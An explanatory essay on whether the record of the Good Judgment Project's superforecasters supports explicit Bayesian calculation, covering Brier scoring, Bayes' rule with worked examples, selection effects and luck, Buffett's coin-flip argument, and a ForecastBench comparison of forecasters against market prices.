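# Does the success of superforecasters show that explicit Bayesian calculation is useful?

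## Forecasting tournaments, accuracy scores and Bayes' rule

In a forecasting tournament, people assign probabilities to future events and the organisers score them against what happens. US intelligence agencies funded the best-known one, which ran from 2011 to 2015, and a research team called the Good Judgment Project (GJP) won it. GJP called volunteers "superforecasters" if they ranked in about the top 2% for accuracy in a given year. People who recommend Bayesian reasoning, which means using Bayes' rule to revise probabilities, often cite the superforecasters as proof that it works. The strength of this evidence depends heavily on how GJP selected the superforecasters and on what "Bayesian" means.

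### The tournament

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 29,000 political predictions from 284 experts and published the results in 2005. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) recalls that the experts were overconfident and had trouble beating even simple statistical models. In 2011 a National Academy of Sciences report pressed the intelligence agencies to systematically track how accurate their analysts' probability judgments were. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) presents the tournament as the response to that report. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the agencies' research arm, sponsored the tournament to find better ways to draw out, weight and combine many people's judgments.

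Five research teams entered, and each recruited its own forecasters and sent IARPA a probability for every open question, every day. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led GJP. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) reports that GJP was so far ahead after two years that IARPA stopped funding the other four teams. GJP submitted pooled forecasts. Its algorithm averaged individual forecasts, giving more weight to recent ones and to forecasters with good records, and then pushed the average towards 0 or 1. GJP's victory was therefore the result of a crowd and an algorithm together, whereas the argument about Bayesian reasoning concerns the records of individual people within the crowd.

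The questions came from the intelligence community, and each had a definite answer by a set date. One asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012, and another asked who would become president of Russia in 2012. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, notes that the organisers tried to choose questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%, which excluded trivially easy ones. Over the four seasons, 482 questions resolved. Half stayed open for at least 82 days, and volunteers could revise their forecasts as often as they liked.

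GJP began its first year with 2,246 participants, according to *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014). Moore and colleagues analysed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 people made over three years. *Superforecasting* (Schoemaker and Tetlock, 2016) reports more than 25,000 forecasters and well over a million predictions for the whole IARPA initiative. None of these groups was representative of the public. GJP recruited through professional societies, alumni associations and science blogs, required a bachelor's degree, and gave applicants about two hours of tests. Its early volunteers were 83% male, with an average age of 36. They received a modest payment for taking part, regardless of accuracy, and a place on a leaderboard if they did well.

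### How GJP chose its superforecasters

GJP ran experiments as well as competing. In the first year it randomly assigned volunteers to twelve conditions, which differed in the training people received and in whether they worked alone, alone but able to see other people's forecasts, in teams, or in a prediction market (where people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event occurs). At the end of the year it put the five best performers from each condition, sixty people, into five elite teams of twelve. Sixty out of 2,246 is about 2.7%, so "top 2%" is approximate for that first cohort.

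*Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes how forecasters gained elite status across the seasons. They had to finish in the top 2% of their own condition, by accuracy score or, for market traders, by play-money earnings. They kept that status in later seasons unless they dropped out or asked to return to the ordinary crowd. By the fourth season, 261 elite forecasters were active.

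People competed for the superforecaster title only within their own condition, so a score that earned it in one condition might have fallen short in another. Selection also changed how people worked, because from their second year on, the first superforecasters had a flattering title and teammates who had all done well the year before. Their later scores therefore reflect both their talent and this unusual setting, and the raw numbers do not separate the two.

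The threshold is also a convention. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of *Superforecasting*, the 2015 book by Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, points out that any group of forecasters has a top two percent, and that Tetlock gave this one a name. The procedure did not require a gap in ability between those who just qualified and those who just missed. The title has since spread beyond the tournament. Good Judgment Inc, the project's commercial successor, employs many of the original cohort along with newer recruits chosen for their accuracy. *Superforecasters* (Karvetski, 2021) compares 219 superforecasters with the public on questions from the six years after 2015.

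### The Brier score

IARPA measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes. An event that happens counts as 1 and one that does not counts as 0. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a president will leave office by June, the score is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the president leaves by then and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if not. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

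The squaring makes confident mistakes expensive, and it also rewards honesty. Let *p* be the probability a forecaster really believes and *q* the one they report. The score they should expect is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The last term does not depend on the report. The term before it is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so reporting a probability higher or lower than one believes makes the expected score worse. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

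All these numbers are on a scale from 0 to 1. GJP's figures are on a scale from 0 to 2, because it used an older form of the score that adds the squared gap for "it happens" to the squared gap for "it does not happen". This doubles the score for a yes-or-no question. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues give the example of a 90% forecast, which scores 0.02 if the event occurs and 1.62 if it does not. On the 0 to 1 scale, those scores are 0.01 and 0.81. When GJP reports that one group was 30% more accurate than another, on Kokotajlo's reading it seems to mean that the first group's Brier score was 30% lower.

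GJP scored every day on which a question was open. If a volunteer didn't update a forecast, it carried over to the next day, so leaving an outdated forecast in place continued to hurt the volunteer's score. For questions a volunteer skipped, GJP filled in a score from the rest of the group, so volunteers had little to gain by avoiding hard questions.

A sensible forecast can score terribly. In September 2011 GJP's volunteers were asked whether a lethal confrontation would take place in the South or East China Sea by the end of December. The best forecasters started at roughly 20%, the rate of such clashes in past four-month periods, and gradually lowered their forecasts. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Teams trained by GJP averaged 1.44 on the 0 to 2 scale, or 0.72 on the 0 to 1 scale, about what a steady forecast of 15% would score.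 You can tell very little from one question about how well somebody reasons, so GJP averaged scores over dozens.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should move a probability. It is simplest in terms of odds, the chance that something will happen set against the chance that it will not:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

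The likelihood ratio is how many times as probable the evidence is if the event will happen as if it will not. Say a forecaster thinks a coalition government has a 10% chance of falling this year. This starting probability is the prior, equivalent to odds of 1 to 9. Then a junior partner publicly threatens to walk out. The forecaster judges that such a threat is three times as likely from a coalition that will collapse as from one that will survive. Multiplying the prior odds by this likelihood ratio gives odds of 3 to 9, or a probability of 25%.

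Bayes' rule supplies only the multiplication, so the forecaster has to choose the inputs. The 10% might come from how often comparable governments have fallen in the past, but somebody has to decide which governments are comparable. The likelihood ratio of three is a judgment about how politicians behave. Updating on a bad judgment can worsen a Brier score as much as failing to update. If the right probability is 25%, a forecaster who stays at 10% has an expected score that is worse by (0.25 − 0.10)² = 0.0225 for each day of delay. If the threat was only for show and the right probability is still 10%, a forecaster who applied the rule and moved to 25% does worse by the same amount.

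Time passing without an event is also evidence that it won't happen. The starting forecast on the China Sea question was 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. If we assume that a clash, if one is coming, is equally likely on any day of the four months, then two quiet months are half as probable if a clash is coming as they are if none is. This likelihood ratio of one half lowers the odds to 1 to 8 and the probability to about 11%. The best forecasters on that question produced a slow decline of this sort.

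### What "Bayesian" can mean

A forecaster who went from 20% on 1 September to 11% by 1 November might have used explicit Bayesian calculation, which means writing down a prior and a likelihood ratio and computing the new probability from them, as in the sum above. Or the forecaster might have noticed that half the time had gone and nothing had happened, and lowered the number until it felt right. That is Bayesian-style updating, in which a person revises a numerical probability by judgment as evidence arrives, without applying the formula. GJP's database would hold the same two numbers in both cases.

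An observer who has only the database can check whether a person's forecasts behave as if the person had followed Bayes' rule, but this leaves open how the person arrived at them. Someone who follows the rule cannot expect their forecast to rise or fall on average. In the coalition example, suppose the threat has a 60% chance of appearing if the government is going to fall and a 20% chance if it is not. A forecaster at 10% then has a 24% chance of seeing the threat and rising to 25%, and a 76% chance of not seeing it and falling to about 5%. The average of the two new forecasts, weighted by their chances, is still 10%. A forecaster whose numbers drift predictably in one direction, or jump at every headline and then creep back, fails this test even if they were trying to apply the rule.

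Writers on the tournament switch between these meanings, often within the same research group. Moore and colleagues mean calculation when they list Bayes' theorem among the tools that GJP's training suggested to people who understood them. Mellers, Stone and colleagues mean revision by judgment when they write of a "rapid-fire Bayesian capacity to change one's mind quickly in response to news". Tetlock and colleagues suggest that tournaments punish "bad Bayesian updaters", which must refer to how the forecasts turn out, since a tournament can only punish results. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) use the word so broadly in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* that it covers every volunteer in the tournament, however inaccurate, because there Bayesian methods are what allow people to state any degree of belief about a one-off event.

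In a passage of *Superforecasting* that Slate Star Codex quotes, Tetlock and Gardner describe Tim Minto, one of the top performers, as "a Bayesian who does not use Bayes' theorem". The description is consistent because a forecaster can make a habit of revising his estimates without using the theorem to compute them.

### From record to skill, and from skill to method

The popular argument runs from the superforecasters' scores to the usefulness of Bayesian reasoning, and it has to cover that distance in two steps.

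The step from record to skill is the inference that a person with a low Brier score over a season has a lasting ability to forecast. Thousands of people competed, a season had between 85 and 147 resolved questions, and GJP picked the top scorers as its elite, so some of their success could have been luck. Tetlock and colleagues report that the experts they consulted when GJP set up its elite teams disagreed about how much. Some told them to expect nothing, because the lucky winners would soon fall back towards the average, while others expected the group to keep doing well because of its past performance and intelligence. The scores from later years are direct evidence on this disagreement.

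The step from skill to method is the inference that people who forecast well do so because they reason in a Bayesian way. It needs evidence of how they reason, which a list of probabilities and outcomes does not provide. It could therefore fail even if the step from record to skill is sound. For example, a volunteer might read the foreign press every morning, know how parliaments schedule their votes, and revise a forecast within an hour when something changes. Her scores could stay excellent year after year because of her reading and diligence, without her ever calculating a likelihood ratio.

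How much the success of superforecasters shows about Bayesian methods depends on what "Bayesian" means. It may mean only that good forecasts behave roughly as Bayes' rule would have them behave. That follows almost directly from their being good, since large and predictable departures from the rule worsen a forecaster's score. The stronger claim, that people gain accuracy by writing down priors and likelihood ratios and multiplying them, requires evidence that superforecasters did this and that those who did would have scored worse without it. If either turned out to be false, the usefulness of the calculation would still be an open question, because a method can be sound even if its most famous supposed users never used it.

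## The case that superforecasters vindicate Bayesian reasoning

Tetlock and Gardner closed their 2015 book with an appendix of advice, *Ten Commandments for Aspiring Superforecasters*. In the fourth commandment, on balancing underreaction and overreaction to evidence, they write that superforecasters are imperfect Bayesian updaters but better than most people, a claim that later writers built on. They attribute superforecasters' advantage largely to valuing the skill and working at it.

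### The advice on updating

The fourth commandment compares updating to brushing and flossing, which can be boring or uncomfortable but help in the long run. The best forecasters mostly change their probabilities in small steps, such as from 0.4 to 0.35 or from 0.6 to 0.65. They also know to make larger changes when the news is "diagnostic", meaning much more likely in one future than in the other.

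Both habits make sense under Bayes' rule. Lowering a forecast from 40% to 35% is correct if the news is about 0.8 times as likely when the event will happen as when it won't. Raising it from 40% to 90% requires news that is 13.5 times as likely when the event will happen as when it won't. Most daily news is weak evidence, so a good Bayesian will usually change a forecast a little and occasionally a lot.

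The commandment itself contains no such calculations. In its example, an article criticizing North Korea appears in the official Chinese press, which might mean that China is about to put pressure on North Korea or might be an editor's mistake. Anyone deciding between these readings is estimating a likelihood ratio, but Tetlock and Gardner offer no formula for doing so. Kokotajlo goes a little further in his summary of the advice, telling forecasters to think about the likelihood ratio and avoid neglecting base rates.

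The third commandment is to start by asking how often things of this sort happen in situations of this sort, which Tetlock and Gardner call the outside view, and then adjust for the details of the case, the inside view. Slate Star Codex illustrates this with the chance of a new Korean war within ten years. The two Koreas last fought about fifty years ago, so a forecaster might start at no more than 20%, then go down to 15% because North Korea now has fewer allies. Together, the two commandments resemble Bayes' rule in that the forecaster starts with a prior and revises it, but by judgment rather than arithmetic.

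In *Philip Tetlock's 10 Commandments of Superforecasting*, Good Judgment, the company that Tetlock co-founded, advertises the commandments as behaviours "experimentally demonstrated" to improve accuracy. Kokotajlo quotes the book's more careful wording, which describes the guidelines as distilling themes from the book and from training systems that raised accuracy in experiments. An experiment on a whole training course can't show which piece of advice helped, so it supports the fourth commandment only indirectly.

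### How the record became an argument

The book was popular with rationalists, an online community that grew up around the website Less Wrong and tries to reason better using probability theory and psychology. It was also popular with effective altruists, who use evidence and often explicit estimates to decide how to do the most good. Scott Alexander, reviewing the book on Slate Star Codex, wrote that it taught "pretty much the same stuff" as Less Wrong and that he looked forward to quoting Tetlock at people who called those methods stupid. When readers objected that the review was too dismissive, he agreed that evidence that the techniques work was important.

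In *An assessment of methods to improve individual and institutional decision-making*, Paal calls superforecasters "intuitive Bayesians", meaning that they consciously represent their beliefs as numerical probabilities or odds and update them when new information arrives.

The most direct statement of the vindication argument comes from a 2020 exchange of letters between Mauricio, a defender of effective altruism, and Vaden Masrani, a machine-learning researcher. Masrani had argued that a probability is worth little unless it is based on measurements, which would rule out most probabilities for one-off events. In *Human Decision Making*, Mauricio answers that the superforecasters' results provide those measurements. They assigned probabilities to events without close precedents and did better than chance, and better than intelligence analysts with classified information. Mauricio adds that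 they weren't just lucky, because the same people tended to do well in round after round. Mauricio concludes that a count of their hits and misses "seems to provide support for the usefulness of Bayesian analysis".

This is a good reply to Masrani's original complaint. If people's numerical beliefs about unprecedented events match how often those events occur, the beliefs are informative, whether or not anyone had a dataset. But "Bayesian analysis" normally means a calculation, and Mauricio tries to connect the superforecasters' record to it by quoting a passage in which Tetlock and Gardner say that superforecasters rarely calculate. The record supports trusting superforecasters' probabilities, but Mauricio needs further support to conclude that a method of analysis is useful.

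Mauricio also cited the superforecasters' record in support of estimates of risks over the coming century, but withdrew that claim a few days later after reading more of Tetlock. Tetlock had found no evidence that anyone can forecast geopolitics or economics ten years ahead, beyond the obvious. In his earlier study, experts' accuracy fell towards chance for forecasts five years ahead.

Alexander returned to the subject in 2024, in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He imagines that Samotsvety, a team of top forecasters, gives a 17% chance that Joe Biden will be impeached. Events to which the team gives 17% happen about 17% of the time. Other good forecasters would reach a similar number, and news would change it by about as much as most people would think reasonable. An oil trader who used it would make better decisions than one who guessed. Alexander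 concludes that such a number deserves to be called the chance of the event. His argument applies to any process that produces numbers with these properties, and he says there is nothing wrong with reaching them by informal reasoning.

### The argument from theory

These writers also have a theoretical reason to expect Bayesians to forecast well. It starts with the Brier score, which is proper, so a forecaster who wants a good score should report what they really believe. The score then depends on how good those beliefs are.

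Probability theory limits which beliefs can sensibly be held together. Paal points to Dutch book arguments, which show that incoherent beliefs lead to sure losses. Suppose somebody gives a 60% chance that a government will fall this year and a 60% chance that it will survive. They should then consider 60 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the government falls, and for a ticket that pays a dollar if it survives. If they buy both, they spend $1.20 and collect one dollar whatever happens, so they are certain to lose 20 cents.

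Bayes' rule extends this consistency to new evidence. Write *H* for the event, *E* for the evidence, and *P*(*H* | *E*) for the probability of *H* once *E* is known. There are two ways to write the probability that both are true:

*P*(*E*) × *P*(*H* | *E*) = *P*(*H*) × *P*(*E* | *H*).

The same equation holds with "not *H*" in place of *H*. Dividing the first equation by the second cancels *P*(*E*) and gives the odds form of the rule. A forecaster whose conditional probabilities are coherent, and who keeps to them when the evidence comes in, must update this way.

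Coherence alone doesn't make anyone accurate, since a person can be perfectly consistent and wrong about everything. The expected score connects coherence to accuracy. A forecaster who correctly gives an event a probability of *p* expects a Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*). In the earlier example, a coalition had a 10% chance of falling, which gives an expected score of 0.09. Suppose the forecaster then finds out whether the junior partner has threatened to leave. There is a 24% chance that it has, which would raise the forecast to 25%, and a 76% chance that it has not, which would lower it to about 5%. Averaged over both cases, the expected score falls to about 0.083. The improvement always equals the variance of the new forecast, which is never negative. Evidence therefore never worsens the expected score of a forecaster who has the right probabilities and updates by Bayes' rule.

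The forecaster also doesn't have to follow the rule exactly. An error lowers the expected score by the square of its size. If the threat has appeared and the right answer is 25%, a forecaster who guesses 28% loses only 0.0009 in expected score, a twenty-fifth of what they would lose by ignoring the threat and staying at 10%. So anyone who comes close to Bayes' rule, from a sensible prior and with sound likelihoods, should get nearly all of the benefit. This is the best theoretical reason to think that "intuitive Bayesians" would rise to the top of a tournament.

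### What the theory takes for granted

A forecaster needs a sensible prior, because updating correctly from a bad one can increase the error. Suppose a forecaster picks the wrong set of past governments for comparison and starts the coalition question at 30% instead of 10%. Applying the likelihood ratio of three takes them to 56%, which is 31 points above the 25% they would have reached from the right prior. If they had ignored the threat and stayed at 30%, they would have been only 5 points too high.

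Sound likelihoods are no easier to estimate. If two newspapers report the same threat, a careless forecaster might triple the odds for each report and go from 10% to 50%. Bayes' rule requires the probability of the second report given the first, and if the second paper was bound to copy the story, its report adds no evidence. News reports often overlap in this way, and forecasters have to notice the overlap before any formula can account for it.

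The theory also assumes a full list of possibilities. *Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that someone who sits down at a poker table without knowing the rules or what a deck of cards contains would do better to ask how the game works than to assign probabilities to a muddled picture of it. The organisers of the IARPA tournament had already done much of this work by giving each question a fixed set of answers and a date. We therefore learn less from the superforecasters' record about problems where nobody yet knows the possible outcomes.

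Even if all of this is right, it doesn't follow that writing the calculation down helps. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, is broadly sympathetic to Bayesian habits, but he explains in *Bayesian Mindset* that the theorems about rational choice only require people to act as if they were assigning probabilities and values and maximising the result. They don't have to do it on paper, just as most people eat roughly the same number of calories each day without counting them.

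According to the forum essay, imitating an ideal reasoner may not even bring a person closer to the ideal. The argument draws on the theory of the second best from economics. If one condition for the best outcome can't be met, meeting the others more closely may make things worse. An ideal Bayesian weighs every hypothesis, including absurd ones. A human who tried to would never finish, so people use common sense to choose which hypotheses and evidence to consider. Given how much they rely on common sense, it is unclear whether more formality elsewhere improves the answer.

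The essay takes a reasonable case for the other side from a writer it calls Arden. People who must decide under uncertainty already weigh chances roughly, so putting numbers on them exposes the reasoning to "rational pressure". For example, a colleague who sees a written prior of 10% can ask where it came from.

How much the calculation could help depends on how badly people update without it. Someone whose intuition puts the coalition at 28% has almost nothing to gain, but someone who forgets the prior and takes "three times as likely" to mean odds of three to one will say 75%. That error worsens their expected score by 0.25, and writing out the calculation would have prevented it. We can't tell from theory which of these people is more typical of forecasters, or of superforecasters in particular.

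### Two versions of the claim

The claim that superforecasters vindicate Bayesian reasoning can mean two different things. The modest version is that people forecast better if they think in probabilities and revise them in proportion to the evidence. The strong version is that they forecast better if they write down priors and likelihood ratios and calculate with them.

Most of the advocates hold the modest version. In a passage that Slate Star Codex quotes, Tetlock and Gardner say that Bayes' "core insight" of constant, proportionate updating matters far more to superforecasters than the theorem. Alexander and Paal defend numerical beliefs without requiring a calculation. A personal blog post on superforecasting from May 2026 still presents the modest version. It recommends "Bayesian updating" and gives the example of good news that moves a forecast from 43% to 46% and bad news that moves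 it to 41%. The move to 46% would be right for news with a likelihood ratio of about 1.13, but the post recommends steadiness and gives no ratio.

The modest version rules out very little. Masrani readily accepted it in his reply to Mauricio, *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*. He follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that knowledge grows by guessing and correcting mistakes, and he took the "Bayesian spirit" of the superforecasters to mean that they keep criticising their own ideas about the future and fixing the errors. (He and Ben Chugg also defended Popper's side in a 2024 debate with Shapira, *Is P(Doom) Meaningful?*) Masrani's reading omits the fact that Bayes' rule specifies how far to revise a belief, which the advice to correct errors does not. But if an opponent of Bayesian epistemology can describe the same behaviour in his own terms, the behaviour is weak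 evidence for the Bayesian description.

The strong version has fewer defenders. Karnofsky attributes to "some people" the view that one should spell out the probabilities and values whenever practical, and otherwise treat the exercise as a "North Star". He himself thinks the full procedure is too unwieldy for most decisions but useful for important ones with a clear goal. He is also writing about decisions in general, which involve more than forecasts. The evidence Mauricio offers for "Bayesian analysis" supports only the modest version, though the phrase sounds like the strong one. None of these writers claims that the superforecasters earned their scores by calculating.

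The people who come closest to acting on the strong version build software for it. Paal describes a system called BARD (Bayesian ARgumentation via Delphi), in which a group draws a network of causes and effects, attaches probabilities to the links, and has the computer calculate what follows. In a Delphi procedure, group members give their estimates anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise. In an experiment registered in advance, researchers randomly divided 256 people between 25 teams, which used BARD on three probability problems, and a comparison group of 58. People in the comparison group worked alone with ordinary office software and any pen-and-paper techniques they liked. The BARD teams outperformed them by 1.4 to 2.2 standard deviations, a very large difference.

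It is hard to know how much of that difference is due to Bayes' rule, because the BARD users also had teammates and a structured way to discuss the problem, and groups often beat individuals on puzzles without any software. The problems were also closer to logic puzzles than to forecasts, because they contained all the relevant evidence, whereas a forecaster has to find it. Paal notes that nobody had yet systematically studied such networks on questions like those in the IARPA tournament, though Tetlock and some of his colleagues had begun to explore a related approach they call conditional forecast trees.

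## The case that a large enough crowd produces an elite by chance

The first step of the vindication argument is to infer skill from a good forecasting record. Sceptics can object that if enough people make predictions, some will build up excellent records by luck, and an organiser who selects the best records will select those people.

### Prophets and coin-flippers

In an old story, a swindler writes to 10,240 strangers about a company's shares. Half the letters predict that the price will rise that week and half that it will fall. The next week he writes only to the 5,120 people who received the correct prediction, and again predicts a rise to half of them and a fall to the other half. After ten weeks of this, ten people have received ten correct predictions in a row, and he offers to sell them the eleventh. They are impressed, because a guesser has one chance in 1,024 of being right ten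 times running and they don't know about the 10,230 people who received a wrong prediction.

The same thing can happen without a swindler. In a 1984 lecture at Columbia Business School, the investor Warren Buffett imagined 225 million Americans each betting a dollar on a coin flip every morning, with the winners staking everything on the next flip. After twenty mornings, 215 people have called every flip correctly, and each has more than a million dollars. Buffett expects them to write books about their technique and to ask doubters, "If it can't be done, why are there 215 of us?" But 225 million orangutans would also produce about 215 winners. Slate Star Codex raised the same worry about the superforecasters, using the example of a thousand chimps throwing darts at stocks.

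The Good Judgment Project (GJP) published the size of its crowd, so we can estimate what luck alone might have done. Suppose all 2,246 of the first season's volunteers had answered 100 yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin. The average volunteer would get 50 right, but about 64 people would get 60 or more, and the best would get about 67. GJP could have filled its sixty elite places from this group and reported that they were far ahead of the average volunteer.

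Unlike coin flips, the real volunteers' forecasts were probabilities and drew on some knowledge. But every crowd has a top 2%, so the existence of an elite is not evidence of skill. To test for skill, we have to look at how widely the scores were spread and whether the same people stayed on top.

Luck alone would give the coin-tossers' scores a standard deviation of 5, or a variance of 25. Suppose the real scores on such a test had a standard deviation of 7, or a variance of 49. If luck and skill are independent, their variances add, so lasting differences between people would account for the remaining 24, or about half the total. Someone who scored 14 points above average should therefore expect to score only about 7 above average next time. The same fraction, 24/49, gives the correlation between one season's scores and the next. That correlation would be 0.49 in this example, and Kokotajlo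 puts it at 0.65 for GJP's forecasters.

### How many of the winners are skilled?

A simple formula gives the share of skilled people among those with a good record. Let *s* be the share of skilled forecasters in the whole crowd. Let *a* be the chance that a skilled person achieves the record, and *b* the chance that an unskilled person does. In a crowd of *N* people, *Nsa* skilled people and *N*(1 − *s*)*b* unskilled people will achieve it. Dividing the number of skilled winners by the number of all winners cancels *N*:

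*P*(skilled | record) = *sa* / (*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*).

In a hypothetical group of 10,000 people, 1% are skilled. A skilled person has a 50% chance of achieving the record, and an unskilled person has a 2% chance. On average, 50 of the 100 skilled people and 198 of the 9,900 unskilled people succeed. Only about 20% of those 248 people are skilled, even though a skilled person is 25 times as likely to succeed as an unskilled one.

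A second season separates skill from luck much better than a closer look at the first. If the winners face a new and independent set of questions of the same difficulty, 25 of the 50 skilled people succeed again, but only about 4 of the 198 lucky ones do, so the skilled share rises to 86%.

This is Bayes' rule, applied to the forecasters themselves. The prior odds that a given person is skilled are 1 to 99, the likelihood ratio is 25, and each independent success multiplies the odds by 25 again. The answer depends heavily on the prior:

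| Share of skilled forecasters in the crowd | Skilled share after one success | Skilled share after two successes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 38% |
| 1% | 20% | 86% |
| 10% | 74% | 99% |

The formula also applies to the swindler's victims. Ten correct letters are 1,024 times as likely from a writer who knows the future as from one who is guessing. If one writer in a million knows next week's share prices, the chance that this one does is still only about 0.1%. But a sceptic who is certain that nobody can forecast politics has set *s* to zero, so the formula gives zero after any number of successes.

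The 86% figure also depends on the second success being independent of the first. Suppose many of the lucky winners had forecast no change in a quiet year. If the next year is also quiet, they will do well again without having learned anything. If half of them succeed a second time, there will be 99 lucky people and 25 skilled ones, and the skilled share will still be 20%. A good test of persistence therefore needs questions on which the same simple habit wouldn't succeed both times.

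GJP also chose its elite by rank, which changes the calculation slightly. If exactly 200 of the 10,000 people can join the elite and the skilled take 50 of the places, the lucky fill the other 150, so the skilled are still a minority, at 25%. Real forecasters also don't divide neatly into skilled and unskilled, so the formula is better for showing how large the effect of selection can be than for estimating how many superforecasters deserved the title.

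### Buffett's reply

Buffett told the coin-flipping story to argue that luck didn't explain the success of some investors he knew. Many finance professors held that share prices already reflect all available information, so anyone who beats the market year after year is lucky. Buffett asked his audience to suppose that 40 of the 215 winning orangutans came from one zoo in Omaha. He argued that you would then look for a cause at the zoo, such as what the keeper fed them.

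If winners arise by chance, each group's share of them should roughly match its share of the population. A zoo that housed one in every thousand orangutans would be expected to have about 0.2 of a winner, so 40 would need another explanation. The zoo stood for an "intellectual village" that Buffett called Graham-and-Doddsville, after Benjamin Graham and David Dodd, who taught investing at Columbia. Its residents looked for shares that cost much less than the underlying business was worth.

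Buffett also said that he had identified these investors as superior in advance, the most recent of them more than fifteen years before the lecture. He said his audience should ignore him if he had searched thousands of records for a few good names. He started with the four junior employees of Graham's firm in the mid-1950s, including himself, and could trace the records of three.

Walter Schloss, one of the three, shows how much this matters. Before deducting the manager's share, his partnership beat the Standard & Poor's index in 22 of the 28 full years that Buffett listed. Somebody who had an even chance of beating the index each year would do that well about once in 540 tries. Among 10,000 such investors we would expect 18 or 19 records like his, and finding one would mean little. Among four, the chance of even one is below 1%. (This counts only the years he won. It ignores the size of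 his advantage, which was 21.3% a year against 8.4%.)

Even the small group of four involves some selection. Buffett was one of them, and a business school is much more likely to invite a successful investor to speak than a failed one. If all four had done badly, few people would have heard of them. Buffett then added friends and fellow students with good records, so to judge the village as a whole we would need to know how many people took Graham's course and how the rest of them did.

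Buffett himself also pointed out that a hundred winners from the same village would amount to one lucky guess counted a hundred times if they had all copied one persuasive man's calls. He replied that his investors had bought very different shares. GJP's superforecasters are harder to defend on this point, because they worked in teams of twelve and read one another's reasons. If one member persuades the other eleven to lower a forecast and turns out to be right, the database holds twelve good forecasts that came from one judgment. Their scores can still show that the team was good, but they are not twelve independent pieces of evidence.

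GJP guarded against hindsight, as Buffett did, by naming its superforecasters at the end of one season and scoring them on the next season's questions. But to credit Bayesian calculation, we would also need to find the kind of cluster Buffett looked for, with the method more common among the winners than in the whole crowd. Suppose that 1,000 people in a crowd of 10,000 calculate with Bayes' rule, and that the elite has 200 members. If 20 of the 200 calculate, the method is no more common among the winners than in the crowd. If 80 do, then 8% of the people who calculate reached the elite, against 1.3% of everyone else, and the method deserves a closer look. We can't distinguish these cases by interviewing only the winners, because we also need to know how many of the losers calculate.

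A cluster also doesn't show what caused it. Buffett compared his village to a small mining town in Montana with 400 of the country's 1,500 annual cases of a rare cancer. You could rule out chance, but you wouldn't yet know whether the water or the mine was causing the cancer.

### Counting lucky winners among 527 forecasters

In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) did this kind of count on ForecastBench, a benchmark that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs mainly for AI forecasters. Half of its questions come from prediction markets. For these, forecasters see the market's price from ten days before their forecasts are due, so they can score fairly well by repeating it. Dominus asked how many had done better than the market.

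For each entry, Dominus took its Brier score on every resolved market question and subtracted the score of the market's price on the due date. A negative average difference means the entry beat the market. To see how much of that average might be luck, Dominus used bootstrapping, which meant drawing random samples from each entry's questions 2,000 times and recording how much the average changed. This gives a 95% interval for the entry's true average difference from the market. An entry with no true advantage has a 2.5% chance of an interval entirely below zero.

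There were 527 entries with enough questions to test. If none of them had differed from the market, about 13 (2.5%) would have appeared to beat it by luck. But 437 were clearly worse than the market, so they were very unlikely to beat it by luck. The other 90 might have had no advantage, and at the same 2.5% rate, about 2.2 of them would have appeared to beat the market. Two entries did so on this test, almost exactly the number expected by chance.

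Counting every entrant can overstate the sceptics' case, because people who forecast badly enough have almost no chance of winning by luck. A tournament of thousands may contain only a few hundred people who could plausibly reach the top by luck.

The two apparent winners were an AI system called Cassi and the median forecast of a group of superforecasters. Cassi's result had a *p*-value of 0.004, meaning that an entry with no advantage would do that well about once in 250 tries. But if 90 entries had no advantage and their results were independent, there would be a 30% chance that at least one did as well as Cassi. Dominus also applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false discoveries across many tests. No entry beat the market after that correction.

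Dominus nevertheless thinks it fair to read these two results without the correction, because other people had singled out both forecasters before the analysis. FRI had named Cassi in a July 2026 post about AI models reaching parity with superforecasters, and Good Judgment had pointed to the superforecasters in its reply. This defence is weak for Cassi. FRI named Cassi because it had already ranked above the superforecasters on the benchmark's market questions, but Buffett's safeguard works only if the forecaster is named before the good result.

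The superforecasters have a better claim to skill, since they had their title before they answered these questions in July 2024. Their *p*-value was 0.017, or about one chance in sixty. On the 57 market questions that have resolved, the median of 39 superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083, against 0.100 for the market, even though the market price was ten days more recent than the one they had been given. This is modest evidence that the group knew something the market didn't, but weaker evidence about any one of the 39, because a median cancels out many individual errors.

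The benchmark also shows that a coin can be a misleading standard for an unskilled forecaster. ForecastBench converts Brier scores to an index on which a constant forecast of 50% scores 50. According to Dominus, FRI's baseline models scored 51.5 without the market price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. An unskilled forecaster can therefore score far better than a coin by copying a good source. In the formula, this raises *b*, the chance that an unskilled person achieves the record. Some of GJP's volunteers could see other people's forecasts, so part of their accuracy could also have come from copying.

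### Chugg and Masrani against Shapira

Chugg and Masrani, who host the podcast *Increments*, debated Liron Shapira, a defender of Bayesian epistemology, in November 2024. They argued that the superforecasters' record was too modest to support a theory of knowledge, but they didn't claim that it was due to luck.

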